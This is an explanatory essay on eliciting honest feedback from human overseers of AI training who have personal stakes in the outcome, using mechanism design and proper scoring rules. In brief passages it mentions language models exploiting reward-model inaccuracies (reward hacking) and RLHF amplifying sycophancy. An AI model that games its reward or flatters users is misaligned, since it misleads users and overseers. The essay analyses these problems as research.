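# Eliciting honest feedback from overseers who have a stake in the outcome

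## How an overseer's stake gets into AI training

An overseer is a person whose judgment a developer uses to train, grade or approve an AI system. Some overseers compare a chatbot's answers and pick the better one. Others are specialists who correct an AI system's work in their own field, or staff and outside testers who advise on whether a new model is fit for release.

Overseers can have interests in the outcome, which is a less familiar worry than that they make mistakes. The people who know a task best often do it for a living, and they may gain or lose by what the system learns about it. An overseer's stake is what she gains or loses from the decision or the trained behaviour that follows from her report, excluding any pay for accuracy. For example, she has a stake if her job will disappear when the system improves, but a flat hourly wage for rating answers doesn't count as a stake.

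### Where human judgment enters

The best-known route is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides into four steps. First, annotators rank several outputs of a language model by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Second, if more than one annotator ranked the same output, the developer combines the rankings, for instance by majority vote. Third, the developer uses the rankings to build a reward model, a second model that can score any output. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

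Reward models usually use the Bradley-Terry formula. If output A has score r(A) and output B has score r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. During reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point. Without it, the model exploits the reward model's inaccuracies and earns high scores for degenerate outputs, as Rawat (2026) explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*. The formula has no term for why a person preferred A, so a choice she made because A suited her counts the same as one she made because A was better.

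Corrections reach the training data less formally. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (2026) describes how an employer can log an employee's fixes to an AI assistant's drafts, convert them into feedback data and use them to improve a tool that everyone shares. The paper cites a case in which more than 5,000 customer-support workers received an assistant trained on the conversations of successful colleagues. Productivity rose by 15% on average, and novice and lower-skilled workers gained most. The firm benefits, but it is less clear that the workers whose skill the assistant learned do. Start-ups now also pay white-collar professionals to teach their jobs to AI models, as The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports.

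Release decisions need a different sort of judgment, about whether a model's test results are good enough. The people best placed to make it are often employees who have worked on the model for months and whose pay and standing depend on the company doing well. This stake also makes surveys of AI company staff hard to interpret.

How much an overseer's stake matters depends on what the developer wants the judgments for. Coyne points out that OpenAI wanted the annotators for its 2022 InstructGPT project to reproduce its researchers' preferences, and used 75% agreement with the researchers as a soft cutoff in hiring. A developer in that position can catch a slanted answer because she already knows the right one. A stake is a problem mainly when annotators supply evidence about facts the developer does not know, because she then has nothing to check their answers against. If annotators instead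 represent the public, with some authority to decide how a chatbot should behave, their interests may be part of what the developer is asking for.

### The sales representative and her quota

For example, a company might give a sales representative an AI assistant that drafts a sales forecast for her territory every quarter. She corrects each draft, and her corrections become training data for the assistant's next version. The company also uses the corrected forecast to set her quota, the sales figure she has to reach to earn her bonus. This quarter the draft forecast is 100 units, but she expects to sell 120 because she knows a hospital group is about to place a large order. If she enters 120, she will have to sell that many to earn her bonus, whereas she would comfortably beat a quota of 95.

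The company is the principal, the party who asks for the report and acts on it. The hospital order is the representative's private information, which means she knows about it and the company cannot observe it. Economists describe such arrangements as mechanisms, an idea that goes back to Leonid Hurwicz in 1960. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) summarises Hurwicz's mechanism as a system in which people send messages and a rule fixed in advance turns the messages into an outcome. Here, the representative's message is a number and the outcome is a quota. People in such a system look after themselves, so they may withhold information that would hurt them or send false information.

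Every unit she takes off the forecast makes the quota a little easier to meet. Other people gain only if their answer crosses a threshold. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2012) gives the example of a strategy chief who asks a division head how likely it is that a new product will find high demand, and who will fund development only if the answer is above some threshold. The division head gains influence if the project goes ahead. If the threshold is 50% and she believes the probability is 45%, she only has to say 51% to get the project funded. A judgment on whether a model may be released works in much the same way, because a small lie near the threshold can change the decision.

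If the company had asked for a one-off forecast, a low number would have led to one badly set quota. Training makes the harm last longer and spread to more territories. The assistant may learn from the corrections, for example, to lower forecasts when a large order is pending, and then do the same in territories whose representatives never corrected anything.

### Misreporting, motivated belief and withheld effort

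Suppose the corrected forecast is near 100, when the best estimate from everything the representative has seen is 120. Her stake could have produced that number in several ways.

She may have misreported deliberately, typing 95 when she expects 120. Or she may hold a motivated belief, a sincere judgment biased by self-interest. In that case, she has noticed every sign that the hospital order could slip, has not looked hard for signs that it will arrive, and honestly expects 105. Or she may have withheld effort, leaving the draft at 100 and saying nothing about the hospital.

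The company sees nearly the same figure in all of these cases, but each needs a different remedy. If she misreports deliberately, the company can change what she earns by telling the truth, for example with a scoring rule that pays her according to how close her forecast comes to the outcome. Paying her to report her true belief does little about motivated belief, because she already reports what she believes, and the belief is wrong. The company would have to act before her stake affects her judgment, perhaps by asking for the forecast before she learns that it will set her quota. If she withholds effort, she needs a reason to do the work, which could be pay for her time or a credible promise about how the company will use the result.

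There is less evidence that overseers with a stake do these things in AI training than the logic would suggest. Rawat warns that labelers may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated, but does not measure how many are. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* relies on earlier organisational research for its claim that workers begin to hold back knowledge when they expect an employer to reuse it against them. For *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, the Reuters Institute interviewed four freelance journalists who had taken such work. Khaleda Khan spent six months at xAI correcting the chatbot Grok's transcripts and tracing how it came to make up facts, and wondered as she did so whether she was helping to build her replacement. Darius Osborne, who labels AI-generated videos for Meta, often thinks he is training his replacement. Neither described shading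 an answer. This is weak evidence of honesty, because only four people were interviewed and they were speaking on the record about their own work, but it does show that a person can see the conflict clearly and carry on with the job.

Overseers also make honest errors, which don't come from having a stake. Human judgments vary with fatigue, culture, expertise and the wording of instructions, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists typical results: annotators favour longer answers because they look more helpful, and fluent wrong answers over correct ones. Some annotators have no settled view to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two RLHF datasets and found that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point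 scale. Honest error can therefore be large and lean in one direction, but unlike error caused by a stake, it would persist if the stake were removed. If the company stopped using the forecast to set quotas, a representative who had been protecting her bonus would stop distorting it, while one who was tired or confused would go on making the same mistakes.

### Why more raters do not help

The usual way to deal with unreliable judgments is to collect more of them, which works when people's errors cancel out. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) states that averaging many estimates gives an accurate answer if they are independent and unbiased, and that the problem is assuming they are unbiased. That assumption fails when everyone shares a motive that biases their estimates the same way.

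Suppose the company asks many representatives to forecast sales for the same region, and the forecast will set quotas for all of them. Each person's error then has two parts: a shared bias b, which comes from the common wish for a low quota, and individual noise, which averages zero and has a standard deviation (or spread) of s. If the noise is independent from person to person, the average of n forecasts has a mean squared error of

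b² + s²/n.

Only the second term contains n. With a bias of 5 points and a spread of 20, the figures come out like this:

| Raters | Shared bias, squared | Noise | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 400 | 425 |
| 10 | 25 | 40 | 65 |
| 100 | 25 | 4 | 29 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 0.4 | 25.4 |

The first hundred raters are worth hiring because they remove nearly all of the noise. Paying for more adds almost nothing. The company may also be more confident than it should be. If the true figure is 100 and a hundred forecasts average 95, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 91 to 99, which excludes the true figure.

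Noise can be correlated too. *When is a crowd wise?* (2014) also measures accuracy by average squared error, and it allows for crowds whose members' judgments are correlated. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work out what this could mean for annotators who share an employer and working conditions. With a thousand raters in groups of 200, and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the company has the equivalent of about 48 independent raters. Their subject is strain from distressing work rather than self-interest, but the same arithmetic applies to any pressure that raters share, and so does their warning that checking whether raters agree with one another will not remove a slant they have in common.

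Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also trace how a bias shared by some raters carries through RLHF. Suppose a fifth of the labels come from affected raters, who are 15 percentage points more likely than they should be to choose a certain kind of answer. Between two answers of equal merit, the pooled data favours that kind 53% of the time instead of 50%. A reward model that fits this exactly gives the favoured answer an extra 0.12 points. Reinforcement learning then multiplies the odds of that answer by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With λ at 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 3.3, so two answers that were equally likely now appear in a ratio of roughly 77 to 23. These numbers are illustrative, and the size of the effect in real systems is unknown. The amplification itself has firmer support. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira,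 Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses it formally for a different bias, people's liking for answers that agree with them. In the paper's computational experiments, the resulting gaps in reward shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration considered.

Adding 5 points to every forecast would correct the bias only if the company knew the bias was 5. The company cannot observe the bias, and representatives who learn of the adjustment can lower their forecasts by another 5 points. Boutilier considers a principal who tries to reason this way about an expert's incentives, and concludes that the two end up in a guessing game that generally leaves the principal unsure what the expert believes.

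### What it costs to leave interested people out

The simplest response is to ask someone with no stake, as courts do with jurors, and sometimes that is right. But disinterested people usually know less, and the same formula gives a rough estimate of how much accuracy is lost. Imagine outsiders with no quota and no bias, whose forecasts have a spread of 60 because they have never visited the territory. One outsider has a mean squared error of 3,600, against 425 for one self-interested representative. Averaging the forecasts of a hundred outsiders reduces the error to 36, which is still worse than the 29 from a hundred representatives. The outsiders are more accurate only when each group has more than 128 people.

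The numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. Exclusion makes sense where outsiders are cheap, plentiful and reasonably well informed, as they are for a good deal of ordinary chatbot rating. The hospital order is different because perhaps two people at the company know about it, and averaging the answers of any number of outsiders won't supply a fact that none of them has. Boutilier points out that organisations often have to rely on advice from people with a stake in the decision, as when a department hires a colleague or a firm chooses which products to develop. The principal may not even know who has a stake, and so cannot tell whom to exclude.

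### Separating information from motive

The company wants a forecast that depends on what the representative knows but not on her stake. If it ignored her and used last year's sales, her stake would have no influence, but the forecast would also leave out the hospital order.

In mechanism design, a mechanism is incentive compatible if nobody does better by misreporting than by telling the truth. In the strict version that Hurwicz introduced in 1972, telling the truth is each person's best choice whatever the others do. In a weaker version, it only has to be the best choice on average, given what each person expects the others to do.

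The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes a case where the strict version is achievable, which surprised economists at the time. A group of farmers must decide whether to build a shared irrigation system, and each is tempted to understate its value to him so that he pays less. Under the scheme that Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves devised in the early 1970s, the group builds if the reported values add up to more than the cost, and each farmer then pays the cost minus the total the others reported. If the system costs 100 and the others report 70, the last farmer pays 30 if it is built, whatever he reports. Suppose it is worth 50 to him. Understating could then stop the group from building a system he would gladly have bought for 30. If it is worth only 20 to him, he could end up paying more than its value by overstating. He gains nothing by misreporting, because his report affects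 the decision but not his price.

One drawback is that the farmers' payments generally do not add up to the price of the system, and handing back any surplus would spoil their incentive to be honest. Another is that people must be willing to take part, which matters for a representative who can always leave the assistant's draft as it is. Hurwicz proved that in a standard exchange economy no mechanism of the strict kind can both meet that condition and produce fully efficient outcomes.

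An incentive-compatible mechanism gives her a reason to report what she believes, but that belief may itself be shaped by what she wants to be true. The company also has to give her a reason to put effort into the forecast. If it stopped using forecasts to set quotas, she would have no reason to lie about the hospital order, but no particular reason to mention it either. Some firms have tried to deal with both problems through the bonus, by letting salespeople choose their own targets and paying them more if they choose a high target and reach it.

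## Theory: paying for accurate forecasts when the stake is known

One way to get an honest forecast is to pay for accuracy. Suppose the company asks the sales representative how likely the hospital group is to place its order this quarter. Nobody can check her probability when she gives it, but the company will know by the end of the quarter whether the order came, and it can base her pay on her forecast and the outcome. Theorists have worked out which payments make honesty her best choice, and how to adjust them when she also cares what the company does with her answer.

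### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a probability forecast and the eventual outcome into a payment. It is proper if the forecaster maximizes her expected payment by reporting what she believes, and strictly proper if every other report earns her less on average. The stricter condition matters because a merely proper rule may give her no incentive to tell the truth. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) point out in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* that a flat fee of $5 is proper, even though she earns the same whatever she reports.

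A common strictly proper rule uses the squared error. Let x be 1 if the order arrives and 0 if it doesn't, and let r be the probability the representative reports. The company pays her

k(1 − (x − r)²),

where k is the most she can earn. If she believes the probability is p, her expected squared error is p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r², which rearranges to p(1 − p) + (r − p)². Only the second part depends on her report, and it is zero when r equals p. Any other report costs her k(r − p)² on average.

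For example, suppose k is $1,000 and a representative believes the order has a 70% chance of arriving. An honest report earns her $910 if the order arrives and $510 if it doesn't, which averages $790. A report of 50% earns her $750 either way, which is $40 less. Smaller departures from her belief cost her much less, with a one-point change costing 10 cents on average.

There are many other strictly proper rules, and they share a geometry. Each rule can be drawn as a curve G, with her belief p on the horizontal axis and her expected pay for an honest report on the vertical axis. For the squared-error rule, G(p) = k(1 − p + p²), a shallow U-shaped curve that is $1,000 at both ends and $750 in the middle. Each report fixes one payment for each outcome, so her expected pay from that report is a straight line on the graph. The line for a report of 0.7 touches the curve at 0.7 and lies below it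 everywhere else. The lines for all other reports are below the curve at 0.7, so if she believes 0.7, her expected pay is highest when she reports 0.7.

The same construction works for any smooth curve that bends upward throughout, which mathematicians call strictly convex. If G′(r) is the slope of the curve at r, the company pays

G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r) if the order arrives, and G(r) − rG′(r) if it doesn't.

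Conversely, every proper rule comes from some convex curve. If honesty is always best, her honest payoff is the upper edge of a collection of straight lines, which is always convex. Versions of this result go back to McCarthy (1956) and Savage (1971). *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) proves it for any setting where a person's expected payoff is a straight-line function of her private information, which covers many auctions as well as forecasts.

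The theory assumes that the forecaster cares about her average pay and not about how much it varies, an assumption that *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021) says is hard to get right in practice. A cautious representative who believes 0.7 might prefer a guaranteed $750 to a gamble between $910 and $510, and so report a probability closer to 0.5. The company could in principle adjust the rule to her attitude to risk, but it would first have to find out what that attitude is.

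### How a quota threshold distorts the forecast

Now suppose the company raises her quota whenever her forecast is above 0.5, and a raised quota costs her $50 in expected bonus. If she believes the probability is 0.7, an honest report leaves her with $740 ($790 minus $50). A report of 0.5 leaves her with $750, so she reports 0.5. If she believed it was 0.8, she would report honestly, because that would leave her with $790 even after the $50 loss.

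Her stake is 0.05 and the cost of shading her forecast from p down to 0.5 is k(p − 0.5)², both in thousands of dollars. She shades whenever the cost is less than the stake, which is when her belief p is between 0.5 and 0.5 + √(0.05/k).

| k | Highest possible payment | Beliefs she reports as 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | 0.50 to 0.72 |
| 10 | $10,000 | 0.50 to 0.57 |
| 100 | $100,000 | 0.50 to 0.52 |

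Larger payments shrink the distortion slowly. The company has to quadruple k to halve the range, and it would need a k of $500,000 to bring the top of the range down to 0.51, even though the motive it is countering is worth only $50. It could recover much of the money by charging her a fixed fee, which would not change her incentives. But her best and worst results would still differ by $500,000, and few employees would accept that gamble.

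No finite payment removes the distortion completely. The cost of a lie grows with the square of its size, so a very small lie costs almost nothing, while crossing the threshold changes her payoff by the full $50. A representative whose estimate is 0.501 can always save $50 by reporting 0.5.

### Cancelling the stake

Boutilier leaves the accuracy payment alone and cancels the stake instead. He defines the expert's net score as everything she gets from her report: the company's payment plus whatever she gains or loses from the decision that follows. She will report honestly if her net score behaves like a proper scoring rule. The company can arrange this by taking any proper score and subtracting her benefit from the decision her report brings about. Boutilier calls the resulting payment a compensation rule:

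C(r, x) = S(r, x) − b(d, x),

where S is the proper score, d is the decision that report r leads to, and b(d, x) is what that decision is worth to her if the outcome is x.

A raised quota is worth −$50 to the representative, so the company subtracts that value by adding $50 to her pay. When she reports 0.7, it pays her $960 if the order arrives and $560 if it doesn't. The raised quota costs her $50, so she ends up with $910 or $510, as if no quota depended on her forecast. The company makes the opposite adjustment for the division head who wants her product funded. If funding is worth $2,000 to her, the company takes $2,000 off her pay whenever it funds the product, so she no longer gains by exaggerating demand.

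The adjustment can also depend on the outcome. For example, the raised quota might cost the representative only $20 if the hospital order arrives, because she will probably meet it anyway, but $120 if the order falls through. The company waits to see what happens and adds the amount that applies, so it doesn't need to know what she believed.

Boutilier proves that every proper compensation rule has this form. If honesty maximises her net score, then the net score is a proper scoring rule and must come from a convex curve. The company's payment is the net score minus her benefit from the decision, so no accuracy payment can make up for leaving out that subtraction.

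Once the company has cancelled the stake, the accuracy payment can be small. With the $50 adjustment, a k of $100 makes honesty best for every belief, which a k of $10,000 doesn't do without the adjustment. The company could even set k to zero and just refund the $50. This is the cheapest version Boutilier considers, which pays the expert the difference in value to her between the decision she would like best and the one the company takes. It is proper but not strictly proper, so the representative would have no reason to lie, but also no reason to work out how likely the order is. The company needs some accuracy payment if it wants her to put in that effort.

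### What participation costs

The representative may prefer not to give a forecast. Boutilier sets out two conditions that would persuade an expert to take part. One of them, weak participation, requires that her expected payment for an honest report is never negative, whatever she believes. A company that paid the squared-error score with a k of $1,000 and charged a fee of $800 would violate this condition, because a representative who believed 0.5 would expect to lose $50 by answering.

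Even a positive payment may not be enough to get her to give a forecast. Suppose an honest forecast of 0.7 earns her $10 on average but leads the company to raise her quota, which costs her $50. If she thinks the company will leave the quota alone if she says nothing, she is $40 better off keeping quiet. Strong participation rules this out by requiring her net score to be at least as high as her expected benefit from any decision the company might take. She then has no reason to stay silent, whatever she thinks the company would do without her forecast.

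In the quota example, the company can meet the strong condition by paying the squared-error score, charging a fee of three-quarters of k and refunding the $50. If k is $100, a representative who believes 0.7 expects $4 for her accuracy and $50 in compensation. That is a modest amount to pay for an honest forecast of a large order. But if the company wanted the forecast only so that it could raise her quota and save $50 in bonuses, the refund cancels the saving and the company gains nothing.

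In general, strong participation may require paying the expert as much as the biggest difference any decision could make to her. Boutilier notes that the cost is this high only when her interests directly oppose the principal's, and that it falls to zero when they always want the same decision. He therefore advises principals to use experts whose interests are close to their own, whose stakes are small compared with the value of the decision, or whom they can require to forecast. He thinks organisations often meet these conditions, because employees' incentives are usually reasonably well aligned with the company's and outside consultants seldom care much which option the company chooses.

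That is plausible for quotas and product launches, but less so for some of the people who train and approve AI systems. An overseer who expects to lose her job once the system works has a stake close to the value of the job. If an employee's shares would gain $1 million from a model's release, the strong condition would require the company to give her the same $1 million if it held the model back. If the company could require her to make a forecast, it might instead deduct the gain when it released the model, but it would need the power to take $1 million from her.

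The cost also grows with the number of forecasters. In one common design for a prediction market, each forecaster revises the previous forecast and pays the score due to the person who made it, so the organiser pays only for the final forecast. Boutilier finds that this saving disappears when the forecasters have interests of their own. Even if they all want the same thing, the subsidy needed to keep them honest and willing to take part rises in proportion to their number.

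### Knowing the stake only roughly

A company will rarely know exactly what a raised quota costs its representative. Suppose it knows only that the cost is between $30 and $70, so it refunds $50. If the true cost is $70, she still gains $20 by avoiding the higher quota. With a k of $1,000, she understates beliefs between 0.5 and about 0.64. If the true cost is $30, she gains $20 from a raised quota, so she overstates beliefs between about 0.36 and 0.5. The remaining error in the estimate works like a smaller stake, and it can point in either direction.

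Suppose the principal knows what each decision is worth to the expert, for each outcome, to within a range of width δ, and bases the compensation on a figure inside each range. Boutilier shows that the expert can then gain at most 2δ by lying. In the worst case, the principal underestimates by δ what the expert gains from the decision her lie brings about, and overestimates by δ what she would gain from the decision that follows from the truth. If the principal instead follows what Boutilier calls a uniform rule, using the same point in every range, such as the midpoint, the expert can gain at most δ. In the quota example δ is $40, so the limits are $80 and $40. The representative can actually gain at most $20, because the company uses the midpoint and knows that leaving the quota alone costs her nothing.

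Larger lies lose her more accuracy pay, so a limit on what she gains by lying also limits how far she will depart from the truth. Her best report lies within √(4δ/m) of her belief, or within √(2δ/m) under a uniform rule, where m measures how sharply the curve G bends. For the squared-error rule, m is 2k, so under a uniform rule with a δ of $40, her report will be within 0.2 of her belief if k is $1,000 and within about 0.06 if k is $10,000.

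Most of these misreports do the company no harm. A forecast of 0.85 from someone who believes 0.9 leads to the same quota as the truth. Only a lie that crosses the threshold changes the decision, and the representative is most tempted to tell one when her belief is close to the threshold. If the company has chosen its threshold well, it is indifferent at that point to whether the quota is raised. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and raising the quota becomes worth $10 more to the company with each percentage point above it. A lie that prevents the increase then costs the company $10 if the representative believes 0.51 and $140 if she believes 0.64. Raising k therefore reduces the average loss faster than it narrows the range of beliefs at which she would tell such a lie. With beliefs spread evenly, a tenfold increase in k cuts the range by a factor of about three and the average loss by a factor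 of ten.

The company can use this to save money by choosing a curve that bends sharply near the threshold, where a lie could change the decision, and is nearly straight elsewhere. If there are several thresholds, Boutilier recommends bending the curve most sharply near those that would hurt the principal most if crossed. He leaves the practical design of such curves to later work.

The reassurance about small lies holds only if the threshold is set where the risk stops being worthwhile. Suppose a company's written policy allows it to release a model whenever the estimated chance of serious misuse is below 10%, but the company itself judges the risk worthwhile only below 2%. A small lie near 10% can then lead to a release that is much worse for the company than not releasing the model. The bounds also apply only if the company can put some range on the stake, so a company with no idea what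 its overseer stands to gain needs a different mechanism.

### Keeping the threshold secret

If the company doesn't tell the representative how it will use her forecast, she has less incentive to lower it, because she may give up accuracy pay without changing the decision. But some incentive remains, so secrecy doesn't fully replace compensation. Suppose she thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7. Lowering her forecast by an amount d reduces the chance of a higher quota by d/0.4, which saves her 125d dollars on average. With a k of $1,000, it costs her 1,000d² dollars in accuracy pay. Her best choice is to lower the forecast by about 0.06, for a net gain of roughly $4, compared with the almost $50 she could gain when she knew the threshold was 0.5.

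But she still misreports, and over a wider range of beliefs. A representative who believes 0.45 had no reason to lie when she knew the threshold, but now takes 6 points off her forecast. Boutilier concludes more generally that hiding the policy reduces the incentive to misreport without eliminating it. A representative who forecasts every quarter and sees her quota each time can also gradually work out where the threshold is.

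The company can keep its decision threshold secret and still compensate for the representative's stake. It announces the proper score and promises to subtract from it whatever she gains from the decision it eventually takes. She needs to be able to check afterwards which decision the company took, but she doesn't need to know the threshold in advance or what the company would have done if she had given a different forecast.

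### When only the chosen option's outcome is visible

The company's decision about quotas doesn't affect whether the hospital places its order. Many other forecasts are about the effects of the decision itself. For instance, the company may have to choose between two versions of its forecasting assistant, A and B, and ask the representative how likely each is to beat last year's accuracy. It will see the result only for the version it uses.

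Ordinary scoring rules fail here even if she has no stake in the choice. Suppose she believes A has a 50% chance of success and B has a 10% chance, and the company will pick whichever she rates higher. If she is honest, it picks A, and with a k of $1,000 she expects $750. If she says 5% for A and 10% for B, it picks B, and she expects $910 for her accurate forecast of B. She expects an extra $160 from steering the company to the worse version, because its failure is easier to predict.

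Chen and colleagues describe a similar problem in a market where each forecaster earns money by improving on the previous forecast. A company is choosing between solar and wind power. The current forecast gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance. The last forecaster agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one-third. If she says so, the company invests in wind, nobody tests the solar forecast, and she earns nothing for her correction. If she reports solar's chance truthfully but claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, which she considers the worse investment, and she expects to earn 2/9 of a unit for correcting the solar forecast.

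In 2010, Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed that no scoring rule can be strictly proper if the decision maker chooses by a fixed rule with no element of chance. Forecasters then have no reason to be accurate about an option that the decision maker is certain to reject.

A company that consults one expert can often accept this, since it mainly needs the truth about the option it chooses. Othman and Sandholm propose rewarding success as well as accuracy. If the chosen version succeeds, the company pays the representative k(2r − r²), where r is her forecast for that version. If it fails, she pays the company kr². Her expected pay for an honest forecast is kp², which rises with the chance of success, p. She expects $250 if the company picks A and $10 if it picks B, so she wants it to pick A. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) extends the approach to more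 than two outcomes and to a large class of other decision rules. The approach is less reliable in a market, where a forecaster can still profit by overrating an option that earlier forecasters had underrated. This can lead the company to pick that option and pay her for the correction.

A related problem arises when an annotator labels an item and then states how confident she is in the label. In *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation*, Pęski and Stewart (2026) ask when she can be paid for stating her belief accurately without distorting her choice of label. Someone who is unsure of the right answer to a multiple-choice question, but sure that one option is wrong, may earn more by picking the wrong option and confidently predicting that she will fail. Their solution also makes the payment rise with the chance of success. The annotator states what chance of winning a prize she would value as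 much as winning it only if her label is right. This always works for questions about the payoff she expects from her choices. For some other questions, such as whether her score on a long test will pass a cutoff, no payment can make honesty strictly better for her without distorting her answers on the test.

To get the truth about every option, the company has to give every option some chance. It might use the version with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other version 10% of the time. It then divides the representative's score by the probability with which it chose the version it used. Her expected pay is

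0.9 × (score for A ÷ 0.9) + 0.1 × (score for B ÷ 0.1),

which is simply the score for A plus the score for B, as if the company had tested both. She can no longer raise her pay by changing which version it picks. Chen and colleagues compare the company to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If every question might be the one, and the assistant gives more weight to questions that are less likely to come up, students have no reason to neglect any of them. They also prove that a market of this kind can be strictly proper only if every option has some chance of selection.

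The same payment can be adjusted for a stake. If the representative prefers version B because it is less likely to replace her, the company subtracts from her payment the benefit she gets from whichever version it uses, as in Boutilier's rule. It does not divide this adjustment by the probability of choosing that version, because she receives the benefit only once, from the version in use.

The company must sometimes choose an option it believes is worse. It can make this as rare as it likes, but rarer choices require larger payments. If the company picks B only 1% of the time, it has to multiply the score for B by 100, so a $1,000 score becomes $100,000. The forecaster's average pay stays the same, but somebody has to bear the risk. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) proposes an insurance scheme that would transfer this risk from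 the market's organiser to a third party.

Insurance doesn't cover the harm from the bad choice itself. Trying the less promising forecasting assistant in one randomly chosen territory for a quarter does little harm, and a company that makes many small choices like this could reasonably randomise. To randomise the release of a model that overseers think could cause serious harm, the company would have to be ready to release it occasionally against their advice, and the overseers would have to believe that it would.

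## Theory: when the size of the stake is also private

A compensation rule works only if the company knows what the decision is worth to its expert. The company can calculate how a quota affects a bonus, but it has no record of how badly a division head wants her project approved. Cowgill (2026), in *Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs*, asks what a principal can do when only the expert knows her forecast and her stake.

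### A manager who wants the factory to grow

Cowgill's main example is a manufacturer deciding whether to expand capacity for an existing product. Expansion earns the firm 1 if demand is high and loses it 1 if demand is low. On the forecast alone, the firm should expand when the chance of high demand, p, is above 50%. A division manager has private information about that chance. She also wants the expansion because it may bring her a larger budget or more staff, and she gets these benefits even if demand is low. Her stake, θ, is what the benefits are worth to her. It is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, whatever she believes about demand.

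Everyone later sees whether demand was high, so the firm can pay her for accuracy. But when she reports 70%, the firm can't tell whether she expects high demand or just wants the budget.

### Why asking only for the forecast fails

Suppose the firm asks a manager only for p, and there are at least two stakes that a manager with any belief could have. Cowgill proves that if honesty is optimal for managers with either stake, the firm must expand with the same probability whatever they report. The firm can still reward accurate forecasts, but it can't use them for their original purpose of deciding whether to expand.

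If the firm expands whenever the forecast is above 50%, no single charge for expanding will keep managers with different stakes honest. A manager who believes exactly 50% will nudge her report unless she is indifferent between expanding and not expanding. A charge of 0.5 makes her indifferent if her stake is 0.5. With a stake of 0.6, she still gains 0.1 from expansion, so she exaggerates her forecast when her belief is just below the threshold. With a stake of 0.4, she loses 0.1, so she understates her forecast when her belief is just above it.

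The general proof uses the same geometry as scoring rules. Let a(r) be the probability of expansion after a report of r, and let L(r) and H(r) be what the manager pays the firm if demand is low or high. If her true belief is p, the report gives her an expected payoff of

θa(r) − L(r) + p(L(r) − H(r)).

As a function of p, this is a straight line with slope L(r) − H(r). If honesty is optimal, her payoff from telling the truth is again a convex curve, with slope L(p) − H(p) at p. The stake θ does not appear in that slope, so a keen manager and a reluctant one have curves with the same slope at every belief, and the gap between the curves is constant. (The curves may have kinks but not jumps, so the gap can't change at a kink either.) The payments are the same for both managers and cancel out, so the gap equals the difference in their stakes times a(p), which means a(p) is constant too.

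The result covers firms that randomise. Boutilier briefly suggested that a principal unsure of the expert's stake could restore honesty by letting the probability of each decision change smoothly with the forecast. Cowgill's theorem shows that this cannot make every manager exactly honest. Under a smooth rule, a manager whose stake is larger than the firm assumed gains roughly in proportion to a small exaggeration. If the exaggeration is small enough, she loses less than that in accuracy pay, so some lie is always worthwhile.

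The condition that both stakes are possible at every belief matters because, if only keen managers were ever optimistic, the firm could infer the stake from an optimistic forecast and set its charge accordingly.

### Asking for the stake as well

The firm can do better by asking for both numbers, expanding more often for keener managers and charging them for it. Under the best contract in the example, the firm expands when θ + p is at least 1. The manager pays the firm 1 if it expands and demand is low, and nothing otherwise.

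Suppose a manager has a stake of 0.5. If she believes high demand has a 70% chance, she expects to pay 0.3, so she expects to gain 0.2 from the expansion. If she believes the chance is 40%, she expects to pay 0.6, which is more than her stake, so she would rather the firm did not expand. Under the rule, the firm makes the decision she prefers in both cases, so lying about her stake or her belief could only switch it to the decision she likes less.

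The payment has to depend on demand. A manager who reports 70% faces an expected price of 0.3. If the firm charged her a flat 0.3, someone who believed 50% would claim 70%, or 99%, to get a lower price. Under the actual contract she expects to pay 0.5 whatever she claims, because she herself thinks low demand has a 50% chance. Cowgill calls the difference between the low-demand payment and the high-demand payment the tilt. If an honest manager with belief p expects to pay T and the tilt is β, she pays T + pβ after low demand and T − (1 − p)β after high demand. Someone who makes the same report but believes q expects to pay

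T − β(q − p),

which is more than T if the tilt is positive and she is less optimistic than she claims.

Asking managers for their stake avoids the impossibility result because the tilt can differ between managers with the same belief. At a belief of 50%, a manager with a stake of 0.6 gets the expansion and a tilt of 1, while one with a stake of 0.4 gets neither.

Under this contract, the penalty covers the firm's loss when demand is low, so an expansion earns the firm 1 if demand is high and 0 if it is low, which averages p. Because stakes are spread evenly, the firm expands with probability p, so its expected payoff at each belief is p². If beliefs are also spread evenly from 0 to 1, that averages 1/3. The firm would earn less, at most 1/4, by selling the expansion at a fixed price and ignoring demand. It would also earn 1/4 if it learned the manager's forecast for free, expanded whenever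 p was above 50% and charged her nothing.

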